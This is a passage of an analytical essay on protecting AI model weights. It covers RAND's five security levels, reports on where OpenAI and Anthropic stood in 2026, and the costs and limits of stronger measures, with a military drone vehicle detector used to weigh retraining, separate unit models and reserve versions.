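RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out the main scale for protecting weights, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level adds measures to stop a stronger class of attacker. The table gives a few measures for each level and a rough upper limit on the attacker's resources for one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of measures |
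|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | Second login check, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encrypted storage |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | A few monitored central copies, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
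| SL4 | Ordinary operations by capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolation from outside networks, checks on suppliers, far fewer staff with access |
| SL5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks for training and research, hardware that runs a model but never releases its weights |

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and averaged their estimates of what different attackers could do. The average estimated chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software was below 20% for an amateur and above 80% for a top state. RAND also listed the measures that laboratories should adopt first, including central storage and fewer people with access. It judged that all were feasible within a year but none was yet in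 wide use. It described some of the top-level measures as not yet feasible and did not intend the levels as a compliance regime.

RAND's researchers also assumed large models that customers use online, with files of several terabytes that are slow to copy. The vehicle detector's weights take up 100 megabytes and are carried over enemy forces on a drone. Raising a laboratory's security to SL5 would not make the copy on the drone any safer.

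### Where the laboratories stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3 on RAND's security scale. The newspaper relied on security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. Neither that story nor the Hindustan Times account identifies RAND as the assessor or explains how closely the reviewers could inspect the companies' systems, so the rating is less certain than it appears.

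Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that neither company was fully at SL3 and that their security was well below what they needed against a state such as China. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached that standard. It told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

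Progress seems slow. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 by about 2028. In May 2025, she estimated in *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). She also said that researchers at some of them still kept weights on their laptops. This was her personal estimate, and the Financial Times relied on different people, but if both are about right, the two companies gained less than one level in 19 months.

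Meanwhile, the models have become more valuable, so more spies have a reason to get past a given level of security than in 2025. The time to exposure could therefore shorten even as protection improves.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Rosen said that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which could slow the development of new models. Because the companies compete on speed, a laboratory that accepted this delay alone would risk falling behind. This is one reason Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the government should require more of the companies.

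Thiergart explained that many of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens, and that some of them would be hard to replace. American security clearances also take too long for the industry. Engineers could avoid working over a network by moving next to the isolated data centres, but few want to live in a desert. It is also unclear whether a company could keep answering customers' questions at SL5, because every answer has to leave the isolated system.

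She thought that dividing staff into the tight compartments of a secret programme would reduce the companies' productivity too much. For example, suppose the vehicle detector misses trucks in snow. An engineer has to look at the missed frames, check how people labelled them, change the training code and test the result. If the footage, labels and code are in separate compartments, somebody with access to all three has to relay each question between them, and the team may need dozens of rounds. Somebody who sees only the code might spend weeks adjusting it when the fault is in a labelling rule.

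Compartments would still reduce loss through careless talk, which grows with the number of pairs of people who might discuss the work. But they would also prevent conversations that might have solved the problem with the snow.

### Why data and know-how are harder to keep in one place

People who use a model rarely need to read its weights. An analyst can send an image to a program on a guarded server and receive a list of vehicles, without the program letting anyone open the weights file. RAND calls this a permitted interface, and for this reason considers weights easier to protect than the rest of a model.

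The operator can also limit how much data leaves the server each day. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, enough for well over a billion words of answers, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to copy a terabyte of weights. A thief who had to hide in 1% of the traffic would need about 27 years. Even that thief could copy the vehicle detector's weights in one day, so the limit protects only large models.

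Guarding servers also does not stop people from copying a model by collecting its answers. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is more than nine times the total it had earlier attributed to three other Chinese companies.

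An engineer can remember an architecture even after leaving the company and losing their login, and many more people need to know the architecture than need the weights. Thiergart expects algorithmic secrets to be even harder to protect, because some are only a couple of lines of code.

Training data is also difficult to protect because commercial developers collect much of theirs from public sources or buy it from other firms, so they never had sole control of it. Military footage does start in government hands, and an armed force could keep it there by having its own cleared staff label it. At 30 seconds a vehicle, the ten million labels on a million frames would take about 83,000 hours, or some 45 people working for a year. That isn't cheap, but outside labelling firms would no longer hold the data, which is the part whose loss does the most lasting damage.

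Drones need a different kind of protection. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, fourth among its most important tasks, and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights eighth. Some contributors work for a company that sells security services to laboratories, but they list both as work still to do, even though this does not make their employer look good.

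The earlier estimate for drones shows how much such hardware might help. With 50 drones lost a year and a 2% chance that the enemy reads the weights from each, even a tightly enclosed programme had a median time to exposure of eight months. If the hardware cut that chance to 0.1%, wrecks would add 0.05 expected exposures a year to the programme's existing 0.032, and the median would rise to about 8.5 years. For a programme with ten ordinary contractors, the median would rise only from about six months to 1.9 years, because hackers would usually obtain the weights first.

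### Replacing the model instead

An owner who expects theft can try to shorten the period in which a stolen copy is useful. Armies already do this with codes by changing the keys. They also keep some radar and radio settings, called wartime reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that an enemy can't record them and prepare. Similarly, the owner of an AI model can retrain it often, give different units different models, or keep a version back for war.

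Frequent retraining looks very effective at first. Let λ be the annual rate of theft and T the life of each version in years. If a thief gets one version at a time and loses access when the next appears, the share of the time for which the enemy holds the current version is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With λ at 0.32, as in the starting case, the enemy holds the current version 50% of the time if the owner replaces it every five years. Replacing it every year lowers that to 14%, and every three months to 4%.

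Old copies remain useful, however. In RAND's small experiment, a thief kept about four fifths of its advantage against a version that the owner had retrained from scratch on the same data. Over five years, the enemy holds at least one version for 50% of the time on average. Its average advantage is then 0.8 × 50% for having any version, plus 0.2 × 4% for having the current one, or about 41%. With no retraining it would be 50%. Retraining every three months for five years therefore removes less than a fifth of the enemy's advantage, and any further reduction would have to come from new footage.

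The formula also assumes that the thief has to break in again for each new version. But the Chinese military group that Mandiant followed stayed in a network for nearly a year on average, long enough to collect four quarterly versions if the owner kept retraining on the same compromised servers.

Giving separate units separate models limits what one wreck reveals. If an air force flies five versions in equal numbers, an enemy that recovers one has the exact weights of a fifth of the fleet, and it may not know which version is overhead. But the versions share training data, so a disguise that fools one will often fool the others. Shan and colleagues reported success rates of 97.2% against a leaked version and 86.6% against its replacement. At those rates, a disguise prepared on one of five versions would work, on average across the fleet, (97.2 + 4 × 86.6) / 5 = 88.7% of the time. Their models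 recognised faces and skin cancers, so the numbers for trucks could differ a good deal.

Training each unit's model on separate footage would help more, and some units already have such footage. A squadron in the Arctic and another in the Pacific fly over different ground, and each could train its model mainly on its own footage. But each model would then learn from fewer examples. If the Arctic squadron moved to the Pacific, it would have to change models or fly with one trained on almost no jungle footage.

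A model version held in reserve is the easiest to protect because it is not in use. Limiting it to a few hundred people and one network might keep it secret for years, an approach similar to the Defense Science Board's proposal to isolate a small part of the force. The reserve version would have to be trained on footage that the owner had never sent to labelling firms or used in the ordinary model. Otherwise, an enemy with the ordinary model's data could prepare for both. Holding this footage back makes the ordinary model worse, and analysts who rely on that model every day might reasonably object.

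### Cost and retesting

Retraining is affordable for a small detector but not for a large commercial model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The Pentagon could replace any small corrections it adds to such a model, but it can't order a new base model every quarter. It therefore has to depend on the laboratory's security for the largest models, while for vehicle detectors it can choose to retrain instead.

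Each new version also needs testing. Suppose that testers want to know, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, the share of vehicles that a detector misses, and that the true share is 10%. They need about

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,500

independent sightings. Five unit models with four versions a year make 20 rounds of testing and 70,000 sightings. The testers can run recorded footage through every version at little cost, but flight trials need aircraft, crews and vehicles each time. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also calls for new testing after a system changes, so if the detector helped to choose targets, the owner could not simply skip the trials.

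A model held in reserve for wartime gets too little testing. Its owner can try it on closed ranges, but the crews who would depend on it have never seen its mistakes. It also goes out of date in storage unless a team keeps retraining it, even though it may never be used.

The reserve version's advantage would not last long once it was in use. If a thousand drones carrying it came down behind enemy lines each month, and the enemy could read the weights from one in a thousand, the median time to exposure would be three weeks. A commander might still want it, since the first three weeks of a war matter a great deal. But the drones would have to receive the new file at the very start, over networks that the enemy would be attacking, and loading it in advance would put copies back in every depot.
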